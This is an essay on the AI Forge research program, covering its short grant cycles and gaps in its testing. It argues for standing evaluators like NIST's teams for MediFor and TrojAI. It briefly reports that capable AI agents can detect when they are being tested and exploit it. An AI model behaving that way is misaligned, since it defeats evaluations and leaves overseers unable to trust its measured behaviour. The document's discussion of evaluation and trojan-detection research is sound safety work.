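AI Forge, a new American research program, depends on short projects. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with CAISI to fund university research on interpretability (understanding why AI models behave as they do), control (keeping them within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA's guide for researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), explains that these problems receive too little private funding because solving them brings no immediate profit.

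The program addresses several weaknesses of earlier ones. In January 2026 eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the research problems, so the work has possible users from the start. University teams get access to powerful models and computing that they could rarely afford. One of the problems is to build evaluations that predict how AI agents will perform in real use. DARPA argues that today's static benchmarks don't do this credibly, partly because capable agents can detect that they are being tested and exploit it. Another is to compare how successive versions of a model behave, much as NIST wants examiners to retest a forensic tool after an update.

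AI Forge selects projects quickly. According to its site, each university can submit one five-page proposal per cycle, and new calls should come about every six months. The strongest teams present at a "Pitch Day", and the winners get 12 months to do the work. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million per project, excluding computing. CAISSI's annual budget would cover six such projects, with $1 million left over. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there were no results to judge.

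The program has already used its freedom to change direction. AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes a second cycle with a fourth subject, assurance, meaning evidence that people can trust a system for a particular task. The change is smaller than it looks, because both of the new subject's problems closely resemble ones that the first guide had placed under interpretability and control. Still, DARPA revised the list within months, whereas MediFor's main aims dated from 2015, before most people had heard of deepfakes.

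Short awards make it harder to finish slow work. If selection and contract talks take four months, a team with a one-year award would have to apply by the eighth month to continue without a break. The last call before then might come in the sixth month, so the team would be asking for more money with only half its results. Because each university gets only one proposal per cycle, the team might also have to compete with colleagues for the chance to apply.

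Testing is a bigger concern. The process described on the AI Forge site ends with teams demonstrating their results to the program's governing council. DARPA asks for rigorous benchmarks, but the listed steps don't include a sealed test by an independent evaluator like the ones NIST ran for MediFor and TrojAI. A demonstration can show that a method works on examples the team knows well, but it would not have revealed how badly TrojAI's detectors did on the language models of October 2024.

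The eligibility rules also exclude national laboratories and federally funded research centers, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which ran the extra tests of TrojAI's detectors on weaker trojans. These organizations could still act as evaluators outside the grants, but they would need other funding.

### What a standing team can keep

Standing test teams can keep secret data, old versions of models, working copies of detectors, and knowledge of why an earlier test went wrong, all of which short projects tend to lose. Few university groups would keep rerunning MediFor's old containers on new fakes after a grant ended, because such work rarely leads to a publication.

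OpenMFC is the best argument against relying on permanence alone. It used much the same material for years, and nearly all participants stopped entering. A standing team can also become attached to its own methods, or keep an old test because changing it would break a long series of scores. Permanent status doesn't protect a team from politics either, as the past year at CAISSI has shown.

In July 2026 NIST started a program, AI Technology Evaluation, that may be closer to what is needed. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models, and *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that it will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its tests mostly measure how well AI performs useful work, so they wouldn't replace CAISI's tests of dangerous abilities, but the two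 could share data storage, statisticians and publication rules.

The most sensible division of labor is for short projects to find new methods and a standing team to test them. AI Forge encourages teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, which would make the testing easier. Each project could reserve part of its budget for packaging its software so that others can run it. The standing team would then score the software on sealed data when the award ended, and again a year or two later on models built since the software was written. By then many of the students who built the software will have graduated, and the test team may be the only people who still know how to run it.
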